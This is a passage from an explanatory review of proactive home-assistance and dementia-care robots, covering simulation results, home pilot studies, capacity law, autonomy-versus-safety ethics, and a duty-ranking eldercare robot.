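At these rates, on one recorded day with 68 moves, GAP would save the resident 12 of them and disturb 8, while STREAK would add 109. STREAK's result would probably have been worse if the researchers hadn't limited it to two actions at a time. The all-knowing robot saved less than half of the moves because it acted only one step ahead, and people often move several things in quick succession.

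The plain language model's result is weak evidence about language models in general, because the model was GPT-4o mini, a small one from 2024, and a current one might do far better. GPT-4o mini also played the resident, which matters more because the most dramatic failures depended on how the resident behaved. The researchers also tried a scripted resident who never reversed the robot's moves but collected each object from wherever it was. With this resident, STREAK saved 20.3% of moves but disturbed 48.3%, while GAP saved 30.8% and disturbed 10.1%.

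### What a disturbance costs

The net saving doesn't include the extra effort of a disturbed move, such as searching for a bowl that the robot has put in the wrong cupboard. Suppose that each disturbance costs as much effort as *d* ordinary moves. For every 100 moves the resident would have made alone, GAP's benefit is then

17.7 − 11.7*d*.

If *d* is 1, the benefit is 6 moves. It disappears when *d* is about 1.5, and if *d* is 2, the resident would be better off without the robot. With the scripted resident, the break-even point is about 3.

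A healthy person may find the bowl in seconds, but Ruth might have to cross the kitchen twice and reach up with her good arm, which could easily take more effort than one and a half ordinary moves. GAP is clearly the best of the realistic systems in the table, but these results don't show that it would help her.

### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

When a robot misplaces something, it has to make its next prediction about a home it has changed. If it puts the milk in a cupboard, the kitchen no longer looks as it did on any morning the robot learned from, so the robot is more likely to make another mistake.

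Patel and Chernova prove that, under simple assumptions, such a robot eventually gets everything wrong. If it starts by making mistakes 20% of the time and each mistake raises this rate by one percentage point, the rate reaches 100% after 80 mistakes. Those 80 mistakes take about 163 actions on average, compared with about 400 if the rate had stayed at 20%. The proof assumes that nothing repairs the damage. In a real home, the resident puts the milk back. GAP, which learns from such corrections, remained stable in the simulation.

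Training can make the problem worse. All the learned systems retrained every five days on everything that had happened, including their own moves. Suppose a robot puts Ruth's mug on a high shelf and she takes it down again. Both moves go into the log, and a system that learns what usually happens next may learn to put the mug on the shelf. When the researchers tried to prevent this by deleting rejected moves from the training data, net savings with the scripted resident fell by 14.3 percentage points and disturbances rose by 19.1. They suspect that the edited log no longer resembled the home the robot was working in.

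When GAP only observed the scripted resident until the last five days, it saved 36.1% of moves, compared with 30.8% when it learned while acting. But it also disturbed 16.0% instead of 10.1%, probably because it had too few rejections to learn from. If a disturbance is more than about 0.9 times as bad as an ordinary move, the robot that learned while acting did better.

Offline tests remain common, although they use recordings in which nobody responds to the robot. *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning* (Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub, 2026) made its recorded data more realistic by adding stray moves by people, pets and toddlers. The resident might shift a snack closer while watching television, or a toddler might leave a spoon on the floor. These additions test whether a robot can cope with a messy home, but not whether its own actions add to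 the mess.

### What the simulation leaves out

Patel and Chernova's simulation covers only the moving of objects, and treats every ordinary move as the same effort, whether the object is a full saucepan or a teaspoon. The simulated resident mostly tries to minimise effort, though she will also reverse a move that would do harm, such as letting food spoil. Her instructions don't include sentimental attachment, so the results can't show how a widow would react if the robot moved her late husband's photograph. The resident also learns at once about every robot move that doesn't match her plans. This favours the robot, because a real resident might not notice a move made in another room.

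Her goals never change either. The researchers describe a busy person who always has scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns for breakfast. If a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, that person may have time to make a vegetable omelette. This could be the greatest benefit of initiative, but the experiment can't measure it. It also can't measure the harm of doing something a person would benefit from doing herself. After her stroke, Ruth may need the walk to the cupboard as exercise, and a robot that always got there first would record each walk she missed as a success.

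*COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulates more varied residents. A language model generates a personality and habits for each one, then an activity for every hour from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. The robot watches the resident do the first task of an activity and must infer which other tasks it could help with. At the end of each day it receives feedback, which it uses to build a profile of the resident.

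On the last of five days with one person in one home, the robot's F1-based success score was 0.51. When it rotated among three people and three homes, it scored 0.34, or 0.21 without inferring their traits. Experience transferred better between homes than between people. Practice in other homes with the same resident raised its score in a new home from 0.27 to 0.47, while practice with other residents raised its score with a new resident only from 0.26 to 0.34. This suggests that a manufacturer could teach a robot little about Ruth's habits in advance.

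Six real people also took part. The researchers recorded what they intended to do over five days and, in a separate test, had them choose activities and type responses in place of the simulated resident. The scores hardly changed, which is some evidence that the simulated routines are realistic. But none of the six lived with a robot, and the score doesn't subtract the effort of undoing unwanted help. *COOPERA* therefore measures how well a robot guesses what people are doing more than how much work it saves them.

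### Tests with real people

*An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical robot arm that learns one person's breakfast routine at a desk. It has to bring cereal and milk, put them away, and clear up. An empty bowl can mean the person is about to eat or has just finished, so the system keeps track of which stage of the routine they have reached. Each night it reviews the day's video and revises its rules.

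Over five days, the robot's average delay in recognising that help was due fell from about five seconds to one. The researchers measured this on recorded video, so again the person couldn't react. In separate trials, the arm completed 41 of 60 tasks, but brought the milk in only 3 of 10 attempts. When the person switched to a routine with vitamins instead of cereal, the robot's memory of the old routine made it perform worse on the first day than a system with no memory. One nightly update largely fixed this. Ruth's routine is most likely to change suddenly when she is ill, which is a bad time for even one day of confident mistakes.

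The system also sometimes acted when the person had only picked something up for a moment. Lee and colleagues say a robot should often ask in such cases, but theirs can't.

The best evidence from people's homes concerns a robot that could make suggestions but had no arm. *Living with a Mobile Companion Robot in your Own Apartment* (Gross, Scheidig and colleagues, 2019) reports on 20 people aged 62 to 94, living alone in Erfurt, Germany, who each had the robot for a week. It looked for them around the apartment to wish them good night, remind them to drink or suggest a walk. In the 11 homes with complete activity logs, the robot started 1,004 interactions and the residents started 1,246, so the residents also used it by choice.

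Eleven of the 20 participants reacted positively to the robot's unprompted reminders and suggestions. Approval was higher in the second half of the trial, when the robot was more reliable and gave more reminders. Gross and colleagues warn that most participants were comfortable with technology and wanted the project to succeed. A week is also too short to tell whether people would tire of the robot. Most importantly, people could ignore a suggestion to go for a walk, but they would have to deal with a kettle the robot had moved.

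Initiative can also be unhelpful when the robot only talks. In *When May I Help You?*, Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026) had 28 pairs of people solve puzzles in an escape room with a humanoid robot. For half of the pairs, the robot spoke only when they said its name or when it had a hint to give. For the others, it responded to everything they said and offered help after 90 seconds of silence. The more talkative version had over three times as many interactions, partly because it treated every remark as addressed to it. Only 10 of the 14 pairs with that version finished, compared with 13 of 14 with the quieter one. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra talk helped pairs finish.

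People also disagree about how much initiative feels right. In *When Should Robots Intervene?* (2026), some participants found frequent interventions overbearing, while others found them intrusive but companionable. Neither version was consistently preferred, so an average rating would be a poor basis for deciding how much initiative Ruth's robot should take. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends moving from simulations to long trials in homes, with shared measures such as false alarms per resident per day. For a robot like GAP, the equivalent would be disturbances per day and how long each took to put right.

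### When a reversible act is better than a question

If a mistake is easy to reverse, trying something may be less trouble than asking about it. In the act-or-ask rule, the harm *H* of a wrong act is then mostly the effort of undoing it. For a question like "Shall I?", where a "no" means that nothing happens, the robot should act without asking only if its chance of being right is above 1 − *q*/*H*. If it is right 60% of the time, which is close to GAP's record, undoing the act must take less than 2.5 times as much effort as answering the question. The benefit of getting it right also matters. If the effort of undoing the act is more than 1.5 times that benefit, doing nothing is better than acting on the same guess.

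Ruth's stroke slowed her speech, so questions are more of a burden, which favours acting without asking. But it also weakened her arm, and the difficulty of undoing mistakes favours asking. Designers can strengthen the case for acting by having the robot undo its own mistakes. If it remembered where everything came from and had a large "put it back" button, Ruth could often reverse a wrong move with one press. In Patel and Chernova's simulation, the resident had to undo everything herself.

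The robot also needs to know which of its actions it can undo, which Patel and Chernova list among the problems still to solve. It can close a cupboard it has opened, but it can't reseal a tin or take back a message to Ruth's daughter. Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. Returning milk to the fridge is useful after ten minutes but not after a day. The robot can often choose a reversible version of the action it planned. If it isn't sure whether to recycle the newspaper, it can put it on the table for now, where Ruth will see it.

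A robot can also do something between acting at once and asking an open question. The robot in *ProVox* (2025) proposes a next step, such as packing another snack in a child's lunchbox, and waits for the user to agree. The user doesn't have to think of the step but still has to answer. Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026), in *Control Without Control*, analysed people's comments on a feeding robot that used sensors in a pair of glasses to detect chewing and speech. The robot moved forward when the person seemed ready and otherwise paused. Many said they felt in control although they gave no commands. But one had to keep watching because the robot sometimes failed to detect that they were still chewing. A household robot could similarly start slowly and in plain view, and stop if Ruth frowned or reached for the object herself.

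Even a reversible act can be unwelcome. Eight small disturbances a day may bother Ruth, even though she could undo each one in a moment. She could limit them by giving the robot standing permission to move dishes, for example, but not letters or anything in the bedroom.

Ruth's reactions won't always reveal what she thinks, either. GAP treats it as a good sign when the resident builds on what the robot has done. If Ruth is too tired to fetch the bowl she likes and eats from the one the robot brought, the robot will learn to bring the wrong bowl again. It could correct this by asking her once a week, at a quiet moment, which of its habits she would like it to drop.

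## A care robot in the home of a person with dementia

Ruth can tell her robot which habits to drop because she remembers what it did and can judge whether it helped. A person with dementia may be unable to do either, and may refuse in the evening what they agreed to in the morning. Researchers at the University of New Hampshire have run some of the longest home trials of a robot for people with dementia. The robot gives reminders, guides exercise and warns of falls.

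### The New Hampshire pilots

*Systematic Co-Design of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Innovations for Healthy Aging* (Arthanat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on five married couples who each had the robot at home. The trials lasted between one and six months, partly because one couple moved when the person with dementia became more ill and another was often away. In 2025 the university had described the trials as lasting about six months per family.

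| Couple | Ages | Dementia | What the robot did | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 and 88 | Moderate | Reminders about medication, exercise and walks | 4 months |
| 2 | 65 and 63 | Mild | Reminders about medication and exercise, help with meals, weather alerts | 6 months |
| 3 | 78 and 73 | Severe | Medication reminders, fall alerts | 2 months |
| 4 | 82 and 80 | Moderate | Reminders about medication, exercise and meals | 1 month |
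| 5 | 78 and 77 | None (they tested an early version) | Reminders about medication, exercise and meals | 2 months |

The robot was a Stretch, the one-armed wheeled machine from Yang and colleagues' survey, but these routines used its voice and screen rather than its arm. It drove itself without a remote operator. Its software combines readings from cameras, motion detectors and door sensors with a map of the home and the family's instructions to describe the current situation. For example, the person is in the living room, no sensor has raised an alarm, and it is time for morning exercise. A planning program then checks whether any care routine is due. If one is, another program works out the steps, and the robot leaves its charger to deliver a recorded message or video.

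Some routines start at a set time, and others start when something happens. *UNH’s Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) describes a routine that reminded a man to go for a walk with his wife when the temperature rose above 65°F (18°C). *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care* (Downs) describes a routine for a man who had trouble with the microwave. If he stands in front of it for a set number of seconds, the software treats this as a sign of confusion, and the robot drives over and shows him a video of how to use it.

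The researchers came to rely less on clock times. One carer ignored a scheduled reminder, explaining, "I don't trouble her if she's sleeping", so the team made morning routines start when the person woke up.

The *Los Angeles Times* describes a later household in *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*. Brian Marquis, who has dementia and a brain injury, shares a flat with his wife Brenda and a newer Stretch that they call Robbie. Several times a day it rolls out to prompt him to eat, drink or take medicine, and it asks him for a yes or no before an exercise video. It waits until he has gone into the bathroom before reminding him to wash. He said he couldn't remember to wash his face and armpits, and that the robot "kind of set me free almost". Brenda, who uses a wheelchair, can now go shopping without him.

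The published results are encouraging for couple 2. After four months the husband took his medicines mostly without his wife's prompting, put the rubbish out each week after a reminder, and made coffee without help three or four days a week. Couple 1 progressed more slowly. At first the carer watched the robot give reminders but often didn't act on them. She or he improved after the researchers explained that the study was testing the care as well as the robot. The robot also got stuck on rugs, missed its charger and was hard to hear over the television. When it failed at a task the carers had come to rely on it for, the carers had to look after the robot as well as their partners.

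These couples volunteered out of an interest in robotics, and the study had no comparison group. The researchers also excluded people they classed as non-compliant, or whose history of anger or aggression made them a safety risk. The pilots therefore provide little evidence about the hardest situation for such a robot, when a person firmly and repeatedly refuses its help. The researchers plan a larger randomised trial.

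### A reminder that worked and was unwelcome

One participant initially liked the idea of a daily reminder to wear suitable shoes for his walk, but later found it intrusive. Jing Wang, the nursing researcher who studies the project's ethics, explains in the University of New Hampshire's *Research Spotlight* (2025) that the man felt he already knew he could do this and did not need reminding. Wang concluded that researchers and participants should decide together whether to use the robot and what it should do.

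He was probably the husband in couple 2, the only couple in the published results with a goal about what to wear on walks. If so, the couple's carer gave the reminder he disliked +2, the highest rating, because he now always dressed properly without her prompting.

The researchers combine such ratings into one score for each couple:

score = 50 + 10 × Σ*wx* / √(0.7 Σ*w*² + 0.3 (Σ*w*)²).

Here *x* is the rating of each goal, from −2 to +2, and *w* is its weight. A score of 50 means the goals went about as well as expected. If each weight is the goal's importance multiplied by its difficulty, couple 2 scores about 70. If the husband had rated the shoe reminder himself and given it −1 because it made him feel supervised, the score would have dropped to 58. Carers set the goals in consultation with their partners but did the rating themselves, so a reminder could score well even if the person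 it was for resented it.

His complaint may even have been a sign that the reminder had taught him the habit, in which case the robot could stop giving it. Checking only whether he wore the right shoes would not have shown that. Arthanat and colleagues recommend reviewing each routine to decide whether to keep it, simplify it, strengthen it or phase it out.

### Whose decision it is

The shoe reminder was a fairly easy case because the man could explain his objection and the consequences of ignoring him were modest. Knowing whom to defer to is harder when a person's judgement is impaired. The law in many countries starts with decision-making capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision.

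Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person is unable to make a decision if they can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice by any means. A person who retains the information only briefly may still be able to decide, under section 3(3).

Capacity varies with the decision, so a diagnosis of dementia doesn't determine whether a person can make a particular one. Mind's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that somebody may lack capacity for a complicated decision, such as moving into a care home, but still have it for simpler ones. Friends and family can assess capacity for everyday decisions, while a doctor may have to assess it for medical treatment. A man with dementia could therefore be able to decide about his shoes but not about a change of medication.

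When a person lacks capacity, the Act requires whoever decides for them to act in their best interests. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes and values, but may conclude that safety matters more. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities takes a different view in *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, which interprets the guarantee of equality before the law in the UN's disability convention. Under paragraphs 20 and 21, safeguards must above all protect the person's rights, will and preferences. If nobody can establish the person's will and preferences after significant efforts, others should follow the "best interpretation" of them instead of deciding what would be best for the person. The Committee still held this view in 2025, when it asked North Korea to abolish guardianship and all other arrangements in which one person decides for another, according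 to the International Disability Alliance's (2025) collection of its recommendations.

Suppose Ruth develops dementia and still walks to the shop every evening, but has got lost twice. Under a best-interests decision, the robot could tell her to stay in and alert her daughter when the door opens. Someone following the UN approach would start from her wish to go. The robot might remind her to take a phone with location sharing, or offer to ring a neighbour who could walk with her. If she could no longer express a view, her forty years of walking there every evening would count heavily.

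The two approaches often lead to the same answer, because a good best-interests decision also looks for ways to let her walk. They differ when her wish is clear, the danger is serious and no support makes walking safe enough. Governments disagree about how to apply the convention in such cases, and engineers can't settle that dispute by choosing a default setting.

Besides Ruth's current wishes, a robot could defer to her earlier wishes, a partner or relative, or a clinician, but each of these has limited authority.

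Ruth's present wishes matter even when she can't defend them well, because she is the one who will feel frightened or humiliated if the robot keeps talking after she has told it to stop. But a present wish can rest on a false belief, such as that she has already taken a tablet or that her late husband is waiting for her at the shop.

Her earlier wishes can show what she values. Kropf (2025), in *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, argues that relatives can help preserve the autonomy of a person with dementia by drawing on the values that shaped that person's life. They must also be able to justify what they decide. This works only if they decide by her values and not their own convenience. But earlier wishes can also be out of date, as with the shoe reminder, which the man had once wanted and no longer did. A newer wish should replace an older one while the person can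 still make the decision.

A partner usually knows the person best and is there at night. Partners also do much of the work that makes a robot useful. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) tested a robot that led nine people with dementia through mental exercises for a week. Participants completed nearly half of the scheduled sessions, and relatives often helped to start them. But partners also have their own interests, including sleep and time out of the house. Moharana, Panduro and colleagues (2019) found that family carers feel guilty about having to take away some of a person's independence, so it would be unfair to assume that they do so lightly. Some carers are becoming impaired themselves. The carer in couple 1 thought the robot could be valuable "if I started to have memory problems".

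A clinician is the best judge of whether a missed tablet is dangerous, but usually isn't in the home. Clinicians also have no special authority over how much risk a person should accept to go on an evening walk.

It is probably best to decide who has the final say for each routine separately, while the person can still take part, and to review these decisions as the illness changes. The robot shouldn't assess mental capacity itself. Its sensors might detect that Ruth has opened the pillbox three times, but not whether she can weigh the reasons for taking the tablets. It could report this to someone she has approved, who could then talk to her.

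### Why autonomy might outrank safety

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, defend a strong presumption in favour of the user. They wrote for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted a robot called Care-O-bot as a companion for older people living at home. A care robot, they argue, should promote six values:

- autonomy, which is setting one's own goals and choosing how to pursue them;
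- independence, which is being able to carry out those choices without other people's permission or help;
- enablement, which is having the means to do so;
- safety from pain and harm;
- privacy;
- social connectedness, meaning regular contact with people one chooses to see.

The user's autonomy normally comes first when it conflicts with other values. Younger adults may take risks that their families dislike, and they keep this right even if they are forgetful or have poor mobility. Age alone is no reason to treat older people differently. A robot for an older person should therefore respect the same freedom, including the freedom to make mistakes.

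Sorell and Draper argue that autonomy may come before safety when the worst likely harm is tolerable and survivable. Autonomy already gives way when a person's life is in danger, but they reply that this doesn't make safety the higher value, because not every threat to safety leads to major injury. If an older woman would rather be bruised for a week than stay in her chair or use a walking frame, the robot should let her get up, and she should be able to switch off its prompts about the frame. They accept that a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90, but they want the threshold for interference to stay high, since otherwise almost any activity could justify it.

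They allow exceptions for severe harm. If a user asked a robot to drop them from a balcony, the robot should refuse, because it can't tell whether the request is competent and autonomous. It may also sometimes have to report a fall against the user's wishes. Taken alone, their reason for the balcony exception would also justify overriding a user who refuses a walking frame, since a robot can't tell whether that refusal is competent either. The cases differ because death, unlike a bruise, is irreversible. When little is at stake, a robot that can't judge whether a user has capacity should presume that they do.

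A robot can protect its user without taking over. For example, if a sensor detects an overflowing bath, the robot or the house may cut off the water and then ask the user what to do next. Asking an outsider instead would undermine the user's autonomy, unless the user was incapacitated.

A harder conflict arises if, to maintain Ruth's strength, the robot refuses to fetch a cup that she could fetch herself. Sorell and Draper suggest this could be compatible with her autonomy if she agreed to it when the robot arrived. They also consider whether users should have less freedom to take risks when relatives will bear the consequences, and they put the burden of proof on the carers. But they are writing about people with moderate physical disabilities and nearly complete mental abilities, for whom they say the trade-off between autonomy and high dependence doesn't arise.

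That restriction matters in New Hampshire. If a man with dementia breaks his hip, his wife may have to nurse him for months, and he may not have understood this when he took the risk. The argument for autonomy still applies to the decisions he can make, which may include most of those about clothes, food and exercise. It is a good starting point for his other decisions, but it doesn't settle them.

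### Paternalism through a robot

*The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) uses as its central example María, who lives alone after a stroke and has refused a nurse. Her son Matthew, who lives hours away, offers her a robot that would monitor her and send him alerts. If he imposes it on her, its mere presence is paternalistic, and so is each alert it sends without her consent.

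Ghosh and colleagues call this robot-mediated paternalism. It occurs when a robot takes part in an action meant to benefit a user who either doesn't know the action's aim or doesn't want it. They say "robot-mediated" because the robot has no intentions of its own and people designed it to act this way. They are particularly concerned with ableist paternalism, which rests on the assumption that disabled people need help or supervision simply because they are disabled.

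Ghosh and colleagues look for the causes of paternalism at three levels: the unequal power of designers, clinicians, funders and users; the process by which these people decide what counts as a benefit; and the robot's behaviour towards the user. Studying all three is useful because even a polite shoe reminder would be paternalistic if nobody had asked the man whether he wanted one. They plan a checklist for designers, but their framework doesn't yet cover what to do when María and Matthew can't agree.

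Their definition also fits dementia awkwardly. Suppose a man agrees to be prompted to wash and is glad of the prompts, but on some evenings he forgets what they are for. On those evenings the prompts would count as paternalistic because he is unaware of their aim, even if he didn't mind them. Yet his earlier agreement and the lack of any objection now seem enough to make such gentle help acceptable.

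Liedo (2024), in *Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users*, takes the stricter position that a robot should never override a mentally competent older person on its own. A relative who takes the salt off the table may have some standing to do so because of their relationship with the person. Liedo adopts the philosopher Tsung-Hsing Ho's view that a robot can't have such a relationship, so the same act would be harder to justify if a robot did it. Liedo therefore argues that people rather than robots should handle conflicts between autonomy and well-being.

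In practice, the robot would call someone instead of restraining the user, but an alert can intrude too. Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024), in *Social Assistive Robotics*, draw on a political idea of freedom that helps explain why. On this view, people are unfree if others can interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. A man whose wife can secretly turn on a camera or an alarm depends on her choosing not to. He would be freer if they had agreed on what the robot could report, and if it told him whenever it reported something.

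### When intervening seems right

Ghosh and colleagues accept that carers sometimes have to override a person with dementia for safety. The best example from the pilots is the bed alert in New Hampshire. Sanborn describes a husband recovering from a hip fracture who sometimes tried to get up at night. This was probably couple 3, where the person with dementia had poor balance and blood pressure that dropped on standing. When a camera system detected an attempt to get out of bed, the robot, parked near the bedroom, told the person not to stand and alerted the partner. Arthanat and colleagues report that the system correctly detected two attempts, and that the person stayed in bed both times.

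Several facts make the case for intervening unusually strong. The danger was immediate, and another hip fracture could have ended the person's ability to walk and taken away many later choices. Someone who wakes confused may not remember that standing is unsafe, so getting up doesn't necessarily mean they have decided to accept the risk. The robot only spoke and alerted somebody nearby. Without the robot, the partner might have had to stay awake or consider a care home, which would have restricted the person far more.

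The evidence is still limited. Two correct detections don't show how many attempts the system missed or how often it woke the partner for nothing, and nobody recorded what the person in bed thought. People also get up at night for good reasons. Telling someone who needs the toilet to stay in bed doesn't help unless the partner comes quickly to give them an arm to lean on.

The alert also depended on a camera in a place where couple 4 thought one was inappropriate, and the team replaced cameras in private rooms with motion and door sensors. A pressure mat under the sheet might have protected couple 3 with less intrusion. Even when intervention is justified, the robot should use the least intrusive means that works.

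### Giving no more help than necessary

A care robot should also show restraint when it helps with ordinary tasks. Wilson (2022), in *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots*, points out that if a robot always dictated the next correct step, the person would have few choices. Too little help also limits independence, because the person may be unable to finish. Wilson's system, Assist, is designed to give just enough help for the person to continue alone.

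It first estimates how much help someone needs from what they say and where they look. A glance from the task to the robot can be a request for attention, while looking back and forth between them often means that the person wants to check a step. The scale has five levels:

1. The person is working smoothly, so the robot should not interrupt.
2. The person hesitates but may not need help yet.
3. The person wants confirmation that a step was right.
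4. The person is looking for information and may find it alone.
5. The person realises that the robot may be the best source of the information.

The software then plans the remaining steps of the task and chooses a hint about the next one. Its four levels of hint come from a manual that occupational therapists use to assess self-care. The examples here are invented and involve a man making coffee who has forgotten the water.

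| Level of hint | Example |
|---|---|
| Supportive words | "You're doing well. Take your time." |
| Non-directive words | "Is there anything else the machine needs?" |
| Directive words | "Fill the tank with water." |
| Gesture | The robot points to the tank. |

The robot should start with the weakest hint likely to be enough. It needn't begin at the top of the table every time, because someone who is clearly stuck may find more encouragement irritating. Wilson also wants the robot to explain its help so the person can correct its reasoning. If it says "I suggested water because the tank looks empty", the person can reply that they have already filled the jug.

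The microwave routine in New Hampshire is less gradual, since the robot goes straight from detecting a pause to showing a full set of instructions. The man may have paused to decide what to eat or to wait for his soup. A more gradual version would give him longer, ask whether he wanted help, and play the video only if a shorter hint failed. The right steps also depend on the person. The husband in couple 2 struggled with the speed of a video, so the team adjusted it. Someone with more advanced dementia could find an open question such as "Is there anything else the machine needs?" harder to follow than a plain instruction.

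Wilson describes a design but reports no test of whether it preserves autonomy, and says researchers still lack a good way to measure this. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025) applies a similar principle, taken from occupational therapy, to medication, but its evaluation involved healthy adults and people with a professional or personal stake in dementia care. It is still uncertain whether a robot can reliably recognize hesitation when dementia has changed a person's speech and gaze.

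### Warnings that nobody heeds

A robot can also nominally respect a person's choices and still leave them in danger. Menon's *Considering human/machine interactions* gives safety guidance for robots like Care-O-bot that encourage people to do things themselves. Such a robot announces that the oven is on but leaves the user to turn it off, so the warning does nothing if the user has stopped listening. The same is true of a medication reminder. The University of New Hampshire's *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Helping Participants Stay Independent at Home* (2026) states that the robot ensures people comply with its prompts, but the published paper describes a check, by camera or by a list that the couple ticks. Whether the robot should do anything after a person refuses a dose is a separate decision, which some engineers have tried to settle with a formal ranking of duties.

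Menon uses the term "social credibility" for how well a robot follows the norms of a home, for example by not interrupting too often or coming too close. If a robot loses social credibility, its user may ignore its prompts or switch it off. Drivers in one study wanted to be able to turn off an irritating speed warning even though they agreed that it was useful. A warning is especially easy to dismiss when it contradicts what the person believes, which will often be the case for people with dementia. For example, someone may be sure that they never turned the oven on.

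Menon's remedy is to have the robot estimate its social credibility. If this falls below a set level, the robot drops, delays or softens its less important prompts so that the user will still respond to the vital ones. For example, it might stop offering snacks but keep warning about the oven. Prompts can be frequent. *Remindful* (2026) describes a tablet reminder system that delivered 979 reminders to one household in eight weeks, about 17 a day, and 144 to another in four weeks, about five a day.

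The carer in couple 1 ranked the robot's prompts in much the same way, with medication as the obvious priority and "everything else is sort of voluntary". But what counts as minor depends on the person. Offering a drink is a courtesy to most people, but it helps protect the health of someone who forgets to drink. How a robot should respond to a failed prompt also depends on why it failed. In New Hampshire, some people couldn't hear the prompt, some couldn't keep up, and some didn't want to do what it suggested. Giving fewer prompts helps when people don't want to follow them, but lowering the volume would make things worse for those who can't hear them.

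False alarms can also wear out the person who is supposed to respond, so a robot that sounds alarms more readily can end up protecting the person with dementia less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unaided attempt to leave the bed leads to a serious fall 2% of the time, that such a fall does 1,000 units of harm, and that each alarm does the partner 5 units of harm through lost sleep. If the partner always arrives in time, an alarm that is genuine with probability *p* is worth 20*p* − 5, so the robot should sound it whenever *p* is above 25%. If false alarms have led the partner to ignore half of all alarms, though they still wake her, the value drops to 10*p* − 5 and the threshold rises to 50%.

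Some hazards are better handled without depending on anyone's attention. An oven with an automatic cut-off could switch itself off after a warning goes unanswered, and the robot could then ask whether the person is still cooking. This follows Sorell and Draper's approach to the overflowing bath. The cut-off takes one decision away from the user for a few minutes, and turning the oven back on reverses it.

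## An eldercare robot that ranks its tasks by ethical duties

When a person refuses a tablet, a care robot usually has other things to deal with too. Its battery may be running down, and the person may not have left the armchair all morning. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, think a robot should choose between such tasks by comparing how well each would fulfil a set of ethical duties. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a simulated robot and a real one, a small humanoid called Nao, that choose tasks this way.

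The philosopher W. D. Ross called duties of this kind prima facie, meaning that each one binds unless another overrides it. People should keep their promises, for example, but should break a trivial promise to prevent serious harm. Ross offered no general rule for settling such conflicts. The Andersons use software to try to infer one, which they call a principle, from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases.

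### How the robot ranks its tasks

In *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018) represent the robot's situation with ten yes-or-no perceptions. Two concern its battery (low, fully charged) and three concern medicine (a dose is due, the robot has given a reminder, the person has refused). The other five record whether the person has been still for a long time, there has been no interaction, the robot has engaged the person, the robot has given a warning, and the person has ignored the warning.

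The robot has six possible actions:

- charge its battery;
- remind the person to take a medicine, and bring it;
- engage a person who has not moved for some time;
- warn a person who refuses medicine or doesn't respond that it will notify an overseer, typically a doctor;
- notify the overseer if the warning gets no positive response;
- seek a task, by going to a waiting position.

A decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, turns the perceptions into a table that scores each action on seven duties, from −2 (strongly violates the duty) to 2 (strongly fulfils it). The duties are to keep commitments, stay ready for work, prevent harm to the person, do the person good, avoid going without interaction, respect the person's autonomy, and prevent long immobility. The robot uses the principle to compare the actions in pairs and rank them, then carries out the top-ranked action.

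In *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz show the table of scores for a moment when a dose is due. Reminding scores 1 on keeping commitments, and every other action scores −1. Charging scores higher than reminding on staying ready, but keeping commitments takes precedence, so the robot gives the reminder.

### Learning the principle from agreed cases

The GenEth software infers the principle from training cases that each compare two actions (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). An ethicist scores both actions on each duty and enters which one is better, and the program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's.

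Here are two simplified cases with only two duties. In both, a patient has refused a dose and the robot can either notify someone or stay silent.

| Case | Better action | Difference on harm | Difference on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing the dose would do harm | Notify | +2 | −2 |
| Missing the dose would do no harm | Stay silent | 0 | +2 |

The principle has to accept both of these differences and reject their opposites, (−2, +2) and (0, −2). GenEth starts with a principle that accepts everything, then raises the minimum difference it requires on each duty. One pair of minimums can't do the job here, because any pair low enough to accept both correct differences would also accept (0, −2). The program therefore adds an alternative. One action now counts as preferable to another if

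- it does at least 1 better on harm, or
- it does no more than 1 worse on harm and no more than 1 worse on autonomy.

In the published example, a car may take over from its driver, and two parallel cases about staying in lane produce exactly these thresholds. The Andersons chose this form instead of giving each duty a fixed weight because they had proved in earlier work that such weights could not capture how the duties interact.

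GenEth can also detect inconsistent verdicts. If two cases have the same scores but the ethicist prefers opposite actions, the ethicist must either name another feature that distinguishes the cases or allow a wider range of scores. GenEth develops the duties and their ranges through this exchange.

All this assumes that ethicists agree on which features matter in a case, how strongly each is present, and which action is better. The Andersons expect agreement in many areas where robots will work, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat each other. They say a machine should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

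### A refused dose and a low battery

Suppose Ruth has refused her tablet after a reminder and the robot's battery is low. Liao and colleagues give the scores for this situation. The table omits non-interaction and immobility, on which every action scores 0.

| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
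| Remind | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

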